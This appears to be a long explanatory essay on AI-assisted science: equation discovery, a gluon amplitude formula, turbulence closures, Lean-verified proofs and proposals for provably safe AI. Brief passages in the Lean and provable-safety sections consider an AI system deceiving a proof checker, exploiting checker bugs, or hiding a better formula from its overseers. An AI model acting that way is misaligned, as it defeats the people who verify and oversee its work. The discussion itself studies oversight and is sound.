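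That error is easy to catch by hand. The hypercharges in each term must add up to zero, and a reader can check this for every printed term. For example, the term that gives the up quark its mass combines three fields with hypercharges −1/3, −1 and 4/3, which add up to zero. But the model's usual mistake with many fields was to leave terms out, and a reader can't notice a missing term without an independent list of what should be there. The team also kept redundant terms in the training data and left out all the constants.

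Yang and Thomson (2026), in *What Should a Large Language Model See?*, start from data instead. A recording of a field is far too big for a prompt, so they first measure what a physicist would look for:

- whether the ripples in the field fade steadily or oscillate, which suggests whether the law contains a first or second time derivative;
- how quickly ripples of each wavelength fade, which gives the coefficients of the linear terms;
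- whether energy moves from long ripples to short ones, a sign of nonlinear terms;
- whether the pattern drifts in one direction.

The second measurement works because each ripple fades independently under a linear law such as ∂u/∂t = ν∇²u + σu. The rate is νk² − σ, where k is 2π divided by the wavelength, so a straight-line fit of the rate against k² gives both ν and σ.

They passed the results, about 300 tokens of text, to QwQ-32B, an open language model that was already dated, and asked for the equation. The score below is 1 if the proposed terms match the true ones exactly and 0 if none match:

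| What the model saw | Mean score | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the field | 0.720 | 14 of 44 |
| Nothing: the best single guess for all fields | 0.391 | 7 of 44 |
| Measurements of a different field | 0.244 | 4 of 44 |
| Raw slices of the field | 0.225 | 2 of 43 |

The third row is a good control because the model, given wrong measurements, derived wrong equations from them, so it was clearly using the measurements and not just reciting common laws. This also makes the method fairly easy to audit, since a person can read the same 300 tokens and judge whether the equation follows from them.

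The scores were perfect for the six fields with purely linear first-order laws and between 0.50 and 0.63 for the nonlinear groups, because the measurements can show that a nonlinear term exists but not its form. All 44 fields were noise-free, and the terms in their laws came from a list of only eight. Yang and Thomson expect their measurements to be fragile with real data.

### From 32 terms to four factors

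The gluon result of February 2026 is the best counterexample to the idea that field theories don't have short formulas. Gluon amplitudes have a reputation for bulk. Even at "tree level", which leaves out quantum loops, the number of terms in the standard calculation grows roughly like n! for n gluons. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor nevertheless found a one-term formula, valid for every n, for amplitudes in which two gluons have minus helicity and the rest have plus. (Helicity is the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion.)

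The new formula concerns amplitudes with only one minus gluon. The textbook argument that these are zero relies on counting. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, which must pair with either another polarisation vector or a momentum. For almost all momenta, physicists can choose the vectors so that no two pair with each other. This requires n momenta, but the diagrams provide at most n − 2, so the amplitude is zero.

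Guevara and colleagues found a case where that choice is impossible. The momentum of a massless particle splits mathematically into two halves. In the "half-collinear" case, the first halves all line up while the second halves stay free, and the convenient polarisation vectors become infinite. Real gluons in ordinary spacetime can meet this condition only if they are completely parallel. Otherwise, the case exists only for complex momenta or in Klein space, which has two dimensions of time, so no collider will test the formula directly. For generic momenta the old conclusion still holds, as *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) confirms.

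People and models divided the work like this:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and the half-collinear case | Physicists |
| Calculating the amplitudes for up to six gluons | Physicists, by hand |
| Simplifying them and guessing the formula for every n | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Proving the formula, in about 12 hours | An internal OpenAI model |
| Checking the result and writing the paper, in about a week | Physicists |

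The details come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) and the Harvard Gazette (2026). *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, calls the result genuinely new but stresses that the physicists contributed the knowledge of where to look, which built on 2004 work by Edward Witten and others. That seems fair, and it fits *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026), which describes the paper as confirming an earlier conjecture about where these amplitudes are nonzero.

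The hand calculations gave expressions with 1, 2, 8 and 32 terms for three, four, five and six gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro found much shorter versions for a region in which one incoming minus gluon, number 1, decays into n − 1 outgoing plus gluons. It then extended the pattern to every n:

A = (1/2ⁿ⁻²) · ∏ (sg_{m,m+1} + sg_{1,2…m}), with m running from 2 to n − 1.

This is the amplitude without some standard factors. Each gluon has an energy-like number ω, which is negative for gluon 1, and a number z that describes its direction. The symbol sg_{i,j} is the sign, +1 or −1, of ω_i·ω_j·(z_i − z_j). The label 2…m stands for gluons 2 to m treated as one gluon, with their total ω and their ω-weighted average z. Each bracket, divided by 2, is −1, 0 or 1, and so is the whole amplitude.

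The case of four gluons shows where the simplification comes from. The general expression and the short one are

½(sg₂₃·sg₄₁ + sg₁₂·sg₃₄) and ¼(sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁).

Multiplying out the brackets shows that the two expressions agree unless sg₁₂ differs from sg₂₃ and sg₃₄ also differs from sg₄₁. In this region, both pairs can differ only if z₁ is above all the other z values or below all of them. Conservation of momentum rules this out because it makes z₁ a weighted average of the others. For example, if the outgoing gluons have equal ω, and their z values are 3, 4 and 0, then z₁ is 7/3, the first bracket is 1 − 1, and both expressions give zero. The proof for every n uses a similar argument about averages to show that nearly all the terms in the recursion vanish.

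The physicists also tested the formula against constraints they had not used to guess it. One is Weinberg's soft theorem, which determines how an amplitude must behave as the energy of one gluon goes to zero. Others relate amplitudes with the gluons in different orders. Later papers have reached matching results by different methods. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) matches examples calculated in a different formalism, and *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* (2026) obtains the four-gluon amplitude from a calculation in curved spacetime.

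Outside the special region, the expressions stay long. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The general amplitude for five gravitons expands to 44 terms, and the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of gravitons. But in one region, the five-graviton amplitude is a product of three short factors.

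### What makes the equations long

The gluon problem had advantages that have little to do with whether gluons are fields. The physicists had exact, noise-free answers for small cases and a recursion they could use to test a guess for any n. They also had good reason to expect a short answer. In OpenAI's announcement, the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed says that textbook methods in this area often produce expressions that look terribly complicated but turn out to be very simple. Few other research areas have a record of such simplifications.

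Short equations fail when the theory leaves out something that matters at the scale of interest. Leaving out a heavy particle of mass M has little effect when the momentum p is a tenth of M, because the series expands in powers of p²/M², which is then 0.01. At nine tenths of M the ratio is 0.81, and the first few terms are no longer a good approximation. Symmetry can reduce the number of terms at each order, but it can't make p²/M² small.

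Turbulence is the worst case because it has no gap between scales. Its eddies range from the size of the whole flow down to sizes where viscosity smooths them out, often well under a millimetre. Wherever a simulation sets the cutoff between the eddies it follows and those it averages away, eddies just above the cutoff interact strongly with those just below it. Unlike the heavy particle, the averaged flow therefore has no small parameter to expand in.

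## What happened when equation discovery was applied to turbulence?

Ocean eddies 10 to 100 kilometres wide hold most of the ocean's kinetic energy and carry heat and carbon around. The grid points of a typical global climate model are 25 to 100 kilometres apart, too far apart to follow these eddies properly, so the model needs a closure, which approximates the effects of the missing eddies. Zanna and Bolton (2020), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures*, looked for a short formula to serve as this closure. They found one that fitted the data well but made simulations unstable, and other researchers took several years to work out why.

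A coarse simulation has only filtered velocities, which are weighted averages over a region of width Δ. Let u and v be the true velocities in the x and y directions, U and V the filtered ones, and ⟨ ⟩ the filtering. The simulation lacks the quantities

τ_xx = ⟨u²⟩ − U², τ_xy = ⟨uv⟩ − UV, τ_yy = ⟨v²⟩ − V²,

which make up the unresolved stress. In the earlier example, with half the water at speed 1 and half at speed 3, τ_xx is the missing 1. Differences in this stress from place to place speed up or slow down the averaged flow.

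A closure has to estimate the stress from U and V alone. On a coarse grid it can't be exactly right, because flows with the same U can have different stresses. If all the water moved at speed 2, for example, U would be the same but τ_xx would be zero. Most practical closures treat the eddies as extra viscosity, which keeps simulations stable but can only remove energy from the averaged flow. Large-scale motion in the ocean is nearly two-dimensional, and small eddies often feed energy back into larger currents, a process called backscatter that purely viscous closures leave out.

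### Good offline, unstable online

Zanna and Bolton simulated an idealised ocean basin 3,840 kilometres across on a 3.75-kilometre grid and took 1,000 snapshots four days apart. They filtered the snapshots onto a 30-kilometre grid and calculated the force that the eddies lost in the filtering had exerted on the averaged flow. They then ran a sparse regression on candidate terms that all conserved total momentum, dropping those whose coefficients were too uncertain.

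The formula uses three properties of the averaged flow: its rotation ζ = V_x − U_y, its shearing D = U_y + V_x and its stretching E = U_x − V_y, where subscripts mean slopes. The force in the x direction is

S_x ≈ κ·[(ζ² − ζD)_x + (ζE)_y], with κ ≈ −4.87 × 10⁸ m²,

and the force in the y direction has a matching form. There were good signs that this was real physics. The regression had returned six separate coefficients, but they were close enough for the team to replace them with the single constant κ. The two forces also came from one symmetric stress, although nobody had imposed that.

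In an offline test, which compares a closure with stored data, the formula explained 51% to 56% of the variation in the force. Six more terms would have raised this to as much as 80%. The formula did worse in the online test, in which the closure runs inside a simulation. In a 30-kilometre ocean model it was numerically unstable until Zanna and Bolton multiplied it by 0.5, a number they found by trial and error. The halved formula, which was no longer the one the data supported, brought the model's kinetic energy about halfway up to the level of the fine simulation.

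Zanna and Bolton also trained a neural network on the same data. It needed a correction too, because it drove currents to around 10 metres per second. After they multiplied its output by 0.7, the kinetic energy came within about 5% of the fine simulation's. They acknowledge that it is difficult to work out why the network succeeded.

### The same formula every time

Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, repeated the search on simpler flows. They used three set-ups of two-dimensional turbulence and three of convection between a warm plate and a cold one, with several filters and grid sizes. The library for the stress had 546 terms. With every type of filter but one, the turbulence data gave a formula of the same form, with a constant factor that depended on the filter. For a Gaussian filter, the formula was

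τ_xx = (Δ²/12)·(U_x² + U_y²)

τ_xy = (Δ²/12)·(U_x·V_x + U_y·V_y)

τ_yy = (Δ²/12)·(V_x² + V_y²).

The fitted value of the constant 12 was between about 11.3 and 11.7. The discovered formula's correlation with the true stress was around 0.99, compared with below 0.5 for viscous closures. A single snapshot gave practically the same answer as 100 snapshots.

Fluid dynamicists had known this formula since the 1970s as the gradient model, and its main idea needs only school algebra. Suppose the speed rises evenly from 1 to 3 across a region of width Δ. The average of the squared speed is 4⅓ and the square of the average speed is 4, so the missing stress is the difference, ⅓. The slope is 2/Δ, and the formula gives (Δ²/12)·(2/Δ)², which is also ⅓. Real velocities don't change in straight lines, so the gradient model is only the first term of a Taylor series in Δ.

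That derivation doesn't depend on any property of water. As Jakhar and colleagues point out, it works for the filtered product of any two variables, even random ones. The same formula turned up in flow after flow, with the same coefficients, because it follows from the arithmetic of averages. The agreement between the set-ups is therefore weaker evidence for a law of turbulence than a reviewer would normally take it to be.

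### A 0.99 fit that moved no energy

Every simulation that Jakhar and colleagues ran with the gradient model blew up, in turbulence and in convection. For two-dimensional turbulence, the formula itself reveals a serious flaw. The rate at which energy passes from the averaged flow to the unresolved eddies is

P = −[τ_xx·U_x + τ_xy·(U_y + V_x) + τ_yy·V_y].

Water is practically incompressible, so V_y = −U_x. Putting the gradient model into P then gives

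P = −(Δ²/12)·U_x·[(U_y² − V_x²) + (V_x² − U_y²)] = 0.

The closure never transfers kinetic energy in either direction at any point, whereas in the real flow energy passes both ways.

A closure can fit this well and still miss all the energy transfer, because the transfer depends on how the stress lines up with the flow. As a rough analogy, a push at exactly right angles to a cart's motion does no work. Turning the push by 8 degrees leaves its similarity to the original at 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. But the turned push does work, and over a long enough trip it greatly changes the cart's speed. A regression that minimises the error in the stress does little to correct such a small misalignment.

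Jakhar and colleagues call the missing energy transfer the likely reason for the instability, and they are right not to be more certain. In their convection tests they filtered only horizontally, so P was not zero, and the gradient model often matched the transfer of kinetic energy with a correlation above 0.95. Those simulations blew up too, perhaps because the closure represented the backscatter of potential energy poorly. The fitting criterion may not fully explain the instability either. An earlier neural network, trained to minimise basically the same error in two-dimensional turbulence, gave stable and accurate simulations.

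### The next term in the series

In 2025 three of the same researchers changed the rule for choosing a formula. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, still used sparse regression, now with 930 candidate terms. The usual practice is to stop adding terms once the fit to the stress levels off, which happens at the gradient model. The new rule also required the formula to reproduce the energy transfer in both directions. It selected the gradient model plus one more order of the same Taylor series:

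τ_xx = (Δ²/12)·(U_x² + U_y²) + (Δ⁴/288)·(U_xx² + 2U_xy² + U_yy²),

where double subscripts mean second derivatives. The other two components follow the same pattern. Products of second derivatives had been in the 2023 library as well, so the parsimony rule had been discarding the terms that carry the energy.

The extended formula's correlation with the true stress is about 0.99, hardly different from before. Its energy transfer and its behaviour online are very different:

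| Closure | Share of the true energy transfer (offline) | Behaviour in simulations (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient model (Δ² terms) | 0% | Unstable at every resolution |
| With Δ⁴ terms | about 62% | Stable on a fine enough grid |
| With Δ⁴ and Δ⁶ terms | about 78% | Much the same as with Δ⁴ terms |

"Fine enough" means the grid captures over 80% of the flow's enstrophy, which is half the square of its rotation, added up over the whole flow. This is demanding because small eddies contribute much more to enstrophy than to energy. An ocean model whose grid spacing matches the width of its eddies would probably not meet this condition.

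When the simulations were stable, they reproduced how often extreme rotation occurred, a stand-in for extreme weather. Viscous closures failed to do this in the harder cases. But all four test flows were idealised and two-dimensional, and the comparison included no neural network.

The series also converges slowly, as expected without a gap between large and small scales. For the shortest waves that fit on the grid, the Δ⁴ terms are about 1.6 times as large as the Δ² terms. *Data-driven modeling of multiscale phenomena with applications to fluid turbulence* (2025) found the same two orders, including the coefficient Δ⁴/288, with another discovery method. It then added a new field, with its own equation, for the part of the stress that comes only from unresolved eddies acting on each other. In particle physics, too, restoring the missing heavy particle works better than adding more terms to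 the series.

### What reading the formula contributed

Being able to read the formula helped a great deal with the diagnosis and allowed steps that a neural network does not directly permit. Researchers recognised the formula as the gradient model, so they could draw on decades of earlier work, including reports from the 1990s that the model made simulations blow up. They could prove in a few lines that it transfers no energy in two dimensions, so they knew what to require of the next search. They could also replace fitted coefficients with exact ones that depend only on the filter, so the closure needs no refitting for a faster or less viscous flow.

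Zanna and Bolton discovered the instability by running the ocean model, not by reading the formula, and the 80% threshold also came from simulations. Someone who had worked out that P = 0 would know that physics was missing, but not that the simulation would blow up, and the convection closure blew up even though it didn't have that flaw. Readability also didn't lead anyone to the better formula for some forty years. Jakhar and colleagues write that it could have been derived decades ago, but the reason for the gradient model's failure was unclear and most researchers had moved on to viscous closures.

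A reviewer who applied the strong rule using only offline tests would have approved the gradient model, which is short, derivable from first principles and correlated at 0.99 with the truth. They would have rejected Zanna and Bolton's network, even though it did better in the ocean model. Reviewers should therefore accept a closure only if it passes an online test, however readable its formula is.

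### The truth depends on the filter

Researchers calculate the "true" stress in these studies, rather than measuring it, as the difference between a fine simulation and a filtered copy of it, so the stress depends on the filter. A Gaussian filter and a box average both give the coefficient Δ²/12 when their widths match. Some studies apply one after the other, which doubles the coefficient to Δ²/6.

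A sharp filter deletes every wave shorter than a cutoff and leaves the rest alone. The resulting stress has a different pattern and much finer features. Jakhar and colleagues found no consistent formula for this filter, and correlations stayed below 0.4 even when they allowed more terms. The Taylor series doesn't exist for this filter either.

Two developers could submit closures that differ by a factor of two, and each could be correct for its own data, so a formula is incomplete without a description of the filter. Even with that description, a working ocean model usually loses its small eddies through its grid and numerical method, which may not match any filter in the training data. Jakhar and colleagues consider this a major weakness of learning closures offline, whether the closure is a neural network or a formula.

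### Formulas that inherit a network's errors

In these turbulence studies, the regression worked directly on simulation data. Other projects train a neural network first and then fit a formula to it, which adds another way to go wrong. Liang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Bias Inheritance in Neural-Symbolic Discovery of Constitutive Closures Under Function-Class Mismatch*, tested this on chemicals that spread and react along a line:

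u_t = (D(u)·u_x)_x + R(u).

Here u is a concentration, and the task is to find how the diffusion rate D and the reaction rate R depend on u. A network learned the two curves, a second step fitted a short formula to each curve, and a simulation with new starting conditions tested the result.

The formulas reproduced the network's mistakes almost exactly. In all of Liang and colleagues' main tests, the formula's error was between 0.92 and 1.01 times the network's error. In one case with 5% noise in the data, the network's reaction rate was off by 470%. The formula matched the network to within about 2%, so it was also off by 470%. Using PySR for the second step gave longer formulas and the same errors.

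A formula that closely matches the network can't be much closer to the truth than the network is, and it can improve on the network only by disagreeing with it. For example, the law of gravity that PySR extracted from the solar-system network was more accurate than the network. But a short formula can express a smooth, systematic error as easily as it can express the truth.

The study also shows that an online test can be too easy. In one case with clean data, the reaction rate was wrong by 31%, but simulations from new starting conditions were off by only 0.5%. When Liang and colleagues trained on a narrow range of concentrations, the fit and the short simulations both looked better while the recovered laws got worse, because errors in D and R can cancel. Simulations have to run long enough, and under varied enough conditions, to reveal such errors.

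### Closures in 2026

Researchers now use both formulas and neural networks as closures for nearly two-dimensional ocean flow. *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization* (2023) adapted Zanna and Bolton's formula for online use, and filtering its output further helped. *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models* (2025) presents a neural closure. According to Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh, some neural closures do well both offline and online, but they need a lot of training data, are hard to interpret and often fail on flows unlike those they were trained on.

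In *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures*, Zanna and Perezhogin (2026) searched for readable closures in more realistic data, applying sparse regression and genetic programming to output from a climate model with a 0.1-degree ocean grid. The leading term was again part of the gradient model, and it fitted better than the full model because it left out a piece that mostly adds noise. They report that closures of this family now run in global ocean models, but they have not yet tested their new formula in a running simulation.

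Three-dimensional turbulence is a different problem because energy mostly flows towards small eddies, and the gradient model removes too little energy or feeds too much back. In *Discovery of Sparse Invariant Subgrid-Scale Closures via Dissipation-Controlled Training*, Friess, Prakash and Evans (2026) controlled the energy loss during training. In many cases, their short polynomials were about as accurate as a neural network and needed a fraction of the computation. This is encouraging for readable closures, although the training data came from idealised turbulence.

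Researchers increasingly train neural closures for three-dimensional flow inside the simulation, so training penalizes instability from the start. *Differentiable Hybrid Neural-CFD Modelling of Wall-Bounded Turbulence* (2026) does this for flow along walls. Its network adjusts a coefficient in a known viscous formula and corrects the friction at the wall, rather than predicting the whole stress. The paper gives this restriction as one reason training stayed stable.

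Networks that replace the whole simulation have a similar problem. In long runs, they drift into states that the real flow never reaches. *Staying on the Attractor* (2026) collects these states, uses a full simulation to calculate what should happen next, and adds the results to the training data.

A more basic objection applies to both formulas and neural networks. Many arrangements of small eddies can produce the same averaged flow, and they evolve differently. *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence* (2026) argues that a closure with no random component can't represent this uncertainty. If that is right, even a closure that fits the average stress perfectly would understate the uncertainty in a forecast.

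## Can a computer-checked proof replace reading?

A simulation tests a closure only on the flows simulated. A mathematical proof covers every case in its statement. If the proof is formal, a small program can check each step, so nobody has to follow the argument or trust whoever found it.

In recent AI mathematics, the program that checks proofs is usually Lean. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

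### What Lean checks

Lean treats a proof as a piece of data whose type is the statement it proves. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. To conclude Q, the author applies this function to a proof of P, and Lean checks that the input is a proof of P. If the input proves P only for positive numbers, for example, Lean rejects the step. A long proof may contain millions of steps, but each is about this simple.

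Lean's kernel makes these checks. It should reject any invalid step, whether the language model that wrote the proof made a mistake or was trying to deceive. A reviewer still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem.

Lean's kernel failed in July 2026, when it accepted an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture published by Ramana Kumar. The conjecture holds that the four-line halving-and-tripling program mentioned earlier always reaches 1. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the disproof. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator explains that each checker had a different bug that let the proof through. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

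Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) questions the value of a second checker because its author knew of no case where one had caught a false proof that the main kernel accepted. But when an AI system from OpenAI later searched Lean's kernel for more mistakes, nanoda, a second checker, caught every one the system found.

Since October, Lean has also come with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude models wrote the checker and its consistency proof under heavy supervision from Joachim Breitner. A compiler bug could still cause errors, so there is also a version in another programming language. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

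The axioms are the easiest part to check. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. A reviewer should check the list for axioms the author added, because one of them could assume the hard part of the proof. The list also shows whether the proof relies on "sorry", a keyword authors use to leave a gap in an unfinished proof.

The statement needs the most care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives this example:

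for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

A Lean theorem saying that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is at least 3 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since a false statement can't be proved. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If the theorem accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because no n meets both conditions.

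Some statements are also long. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of the standard library. Reviewers can skip the proof, but somebody has to read those definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

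### A one-line law and a 230,000-line proof

The Navier–Stokes equation still fits on one line after adding a term for an outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow that obeys this equation can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. For some equations a reader can work this out by hand. Take

du/dt = u² − u.

If u starts below 1, the second term dominates and u decays to zero. If u starts at 2, the first term dominates and u becomes infinite at t = ln 2, or about 0.69.

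In the Navier–Stokes equation, the term that multiplies velocities together can sharpen the flow, while viscosity smooths it out. There is no general solution that shows which effect is stronger, and conservation of energy doesn't settle it either. If a vortex shrinks to half its width in every direction and its fluid moves twice as fast, its energy halves, because energy is proportional to speed squared times volume (4 × ⅛ = ½). A vortex can therefore keep shrinking and speeding up without needing more energy.

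On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a smooth force acting on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up. The terms in the equation become enormous but almost cancel, so the force needed to balance them stays smooth. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, exchanging 2.7 million messages. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof clearly draws on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows out of infinitely many smooth layers but needed a rougher force.

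Another AI model then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) compares this with a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a person a working week. OpenAI's paper has 166 pages of research mathematics.

The official version of the problem allows a smooth force, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the forced case less interesting and probably much easier. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved blow-up with no outside force, again with extensive help from AI. They computed an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

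A reviewer can read a short differential equation and approve every term without knowing whether its solutions stay finite. In Newton's law of gravity, the singularity is visible from the r² in the denominator. Any singularities of the Navier–Stokes equation would appear in its solutions, and physicists used the equation for well over a century without knowing whether there were any.

The result won't change much in engineering. Real fluids are made of molecules, so the equation stops applying before any speed becomes infinite. Tao (2026) pointed out a few days earlier that people who simulate fluids already know from experience what their methods can and can't do.

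### Checked but not understood

AI systems can now produce formal proofs much faster than mathematicians can absorb them:

| Result in 2026 | Lines of Lean | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth force | about 230,000 | A 166-page paper |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with no force | about 600,000 | A paper with a clear strategy that still needs proper writing |
| Riemann hypothesis | about 17 million | A short note |

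The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with an AI model in November. Reading the proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take 16 years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expects mathematicians to need some time to extract the proof's strategy.

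De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and use. They argue that a solution needs both, and that OpenAI had given mathematicians an answer, but it was not yet clear that this was a solution. They are just as critical of ideas that people find convincing but haven't fully proved, because these can also block progress in a field.

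In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That is fair, but the authority is unusually easy to test, since anyone with a big enough computer can run several independent checkers. The computer may need to be very powerful, though. The Xena post reports that its author ran out of memory trying to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

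Reading an AI system's Lean code may not bring much understanding either. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's projects with Lean's main library, which was written mostly by people. Mathematicians usually shorten a proof by proving a repeated piece once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening available in this way, compared with 73% for the library. The intermediate claims made the proof longer in 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of the library's. Readers will often not find the main ideas in those intermediate claims.

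An accompanying paper is easier to read, but Lean may not have checked the argument in it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

ChatGPT was given a wrong proof that factorises x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product equals −1, whereas the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT turned the proof into a valid Lean proof by using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true and Lean verified it, but the written proof was still wrong.

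Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They don't claim the paper is wrong, but a mathematician who reuses the four-derivative estimate is relying on the written argument, which needs ordinary peer review.

A formal proof can replace reading the argument when the goal is to decide whether a theorem is true, as long as somebody reads the theorem's statement. It is a poor replacement when people want to adapt the argument to another problem.

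### Proofs about AI systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to control AI with the same kind of check. Proofs are hard to find but easy to verify, and one proof checker they cite has only 300 lines of code. They propose roughly the following:

1. A neural network learns to do something useful.
2. AI tools extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.
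3. People, with help from AI, write a specification of what the code must do and must never do.
4. AI produces a proof that the code meets the specification.
5. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run code that doesn't have one.

Computer-checked proofs are appealing for oversight because people don't have to rely on the AI system's honesty for anything in the specification. A readable formula doesn't protect against a system that hides a better one, and a specification does so only if someone thinks to ask for the best available answer.

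The second step is the least developed. MIPS has done it only for small recurrent networks. Tegmark and Omohundro also mention that AI could instead write the code directly, ideally with its proof. In 2025 a team that included Tegmark tested language models on thousands of specifications. The models produced verified code for 82% of those in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, but only 27% of those in Lean. Those figures are already old, and Con-leche is better evidence of what AI can do now. Under an expert's close supervision, Claude wrote both a working proof checker and the proof of its consistency.

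Writing the specification is harder than it looks. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Con-leche's consistency proof has a similar gap, since a checker that rejected every proof would also be consistent. People know con-leche is useful because they have run it, and it accepts all of Lean's main library in about 100 seconds.

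Nobody knows how to write the specification for broader goals. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise and suggest starting with easier requirements, such as making it impossible to enter a computer system without valid credentials.

### A proof covers a model of the world

In 2024 Andrew Dickson raised the more basic objection that a proof covers a model of the world and not the world itself. For example, programmers can prove that their code never changes a certain value in memory, if they assume that memory keeps what the computer writes there. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could flip bits in the rows next to it. The proof would still be valid, but the value could change.

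The difficulty grows as the specification covers more of the world. Proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require an exact model of that database and of everything else the program might contact. Tegmark and Omohundro also want AI systems to prove that a biochemical design is safe before anyone makes it. That proof would need a formal definition of harm and an accurate model of the human body.

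Omohundro has replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He also argues that the Standard Model and general relativity already give a complete formal account of everyday physics, and that engineers have good formal models of fluids, materials and circuits.

The first part of this reply is convincing. Rice's theorem doesn't stop anyone from writing a program that is easy to verify.

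The second part is much weaker, because people can know the basic law without having a model they can calculate with. Even for flowing water, averaging the Navier–Stokes equation over a grid leaves a term with no exact short formula, and a human cell is far more complicated. Researchers choose simplified models of such systems partly by comparing them with measurements, so any errors in those models carry over to a proof based on them.

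Omohundro has since emphasised the narrower aim of protecting software, cryptography and hardware from attack. Proofs look most promising there because people design these systems and can often make them behave like the model used in the proof. Somebody still has to keep testing the hardware for effects that the model leaves out.

### Deriving a formula from background theory

Scientists can use proofs in a similar way to test a discovered formula. They state accepted laws as axioms, and a computer checks whether the new formula follows from them. The gluon formula passed a test of this kind, since its proof started from the established theory.

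AI-Descartes, which Cristina Cornelio and colleagues published in 2023, combines this test with symbolic regression. The search finds formulas that fit the data, and an automated theorem prover checks whether any follow from the axioms. The check helps most when there are few measurements and several formulas fit them about equally well. AI-Hilbert, from an overlapping team in 2024, searches for the formula and its derivation at the same time, but only works if all the laws are polynomials.

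Kepler's third law shows what such a derivation looks like. Suppose a light planet of mass m circles a star of mass M at distance r. It takes a time T to go round, at angular speed ω, and the star pulls it with a force F. Each of these three expressions equals zero:

A₁ = F·r² − G·m·M (Newton's law of gravity)

A₂ = F − m·ω²·r (the force that keeps the planet on a circle)

A₃ = ω·T − 2π (one full turn per period)

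The derivation multiplies each axiom by something and adds the results:

−T²·A₁ + r²·T²·A₂ + m·r³·(ω·T + 2π)·A₃ = m·(G·M·T² − 4π²·r³).

The left side is zero because every axiom is zero, so G·M·T² = 4π²·r³, which is Kepler's law. Finding the multipliers takes some ingenuity or a computer search, but anyone can check them by multiplying out the brackets.

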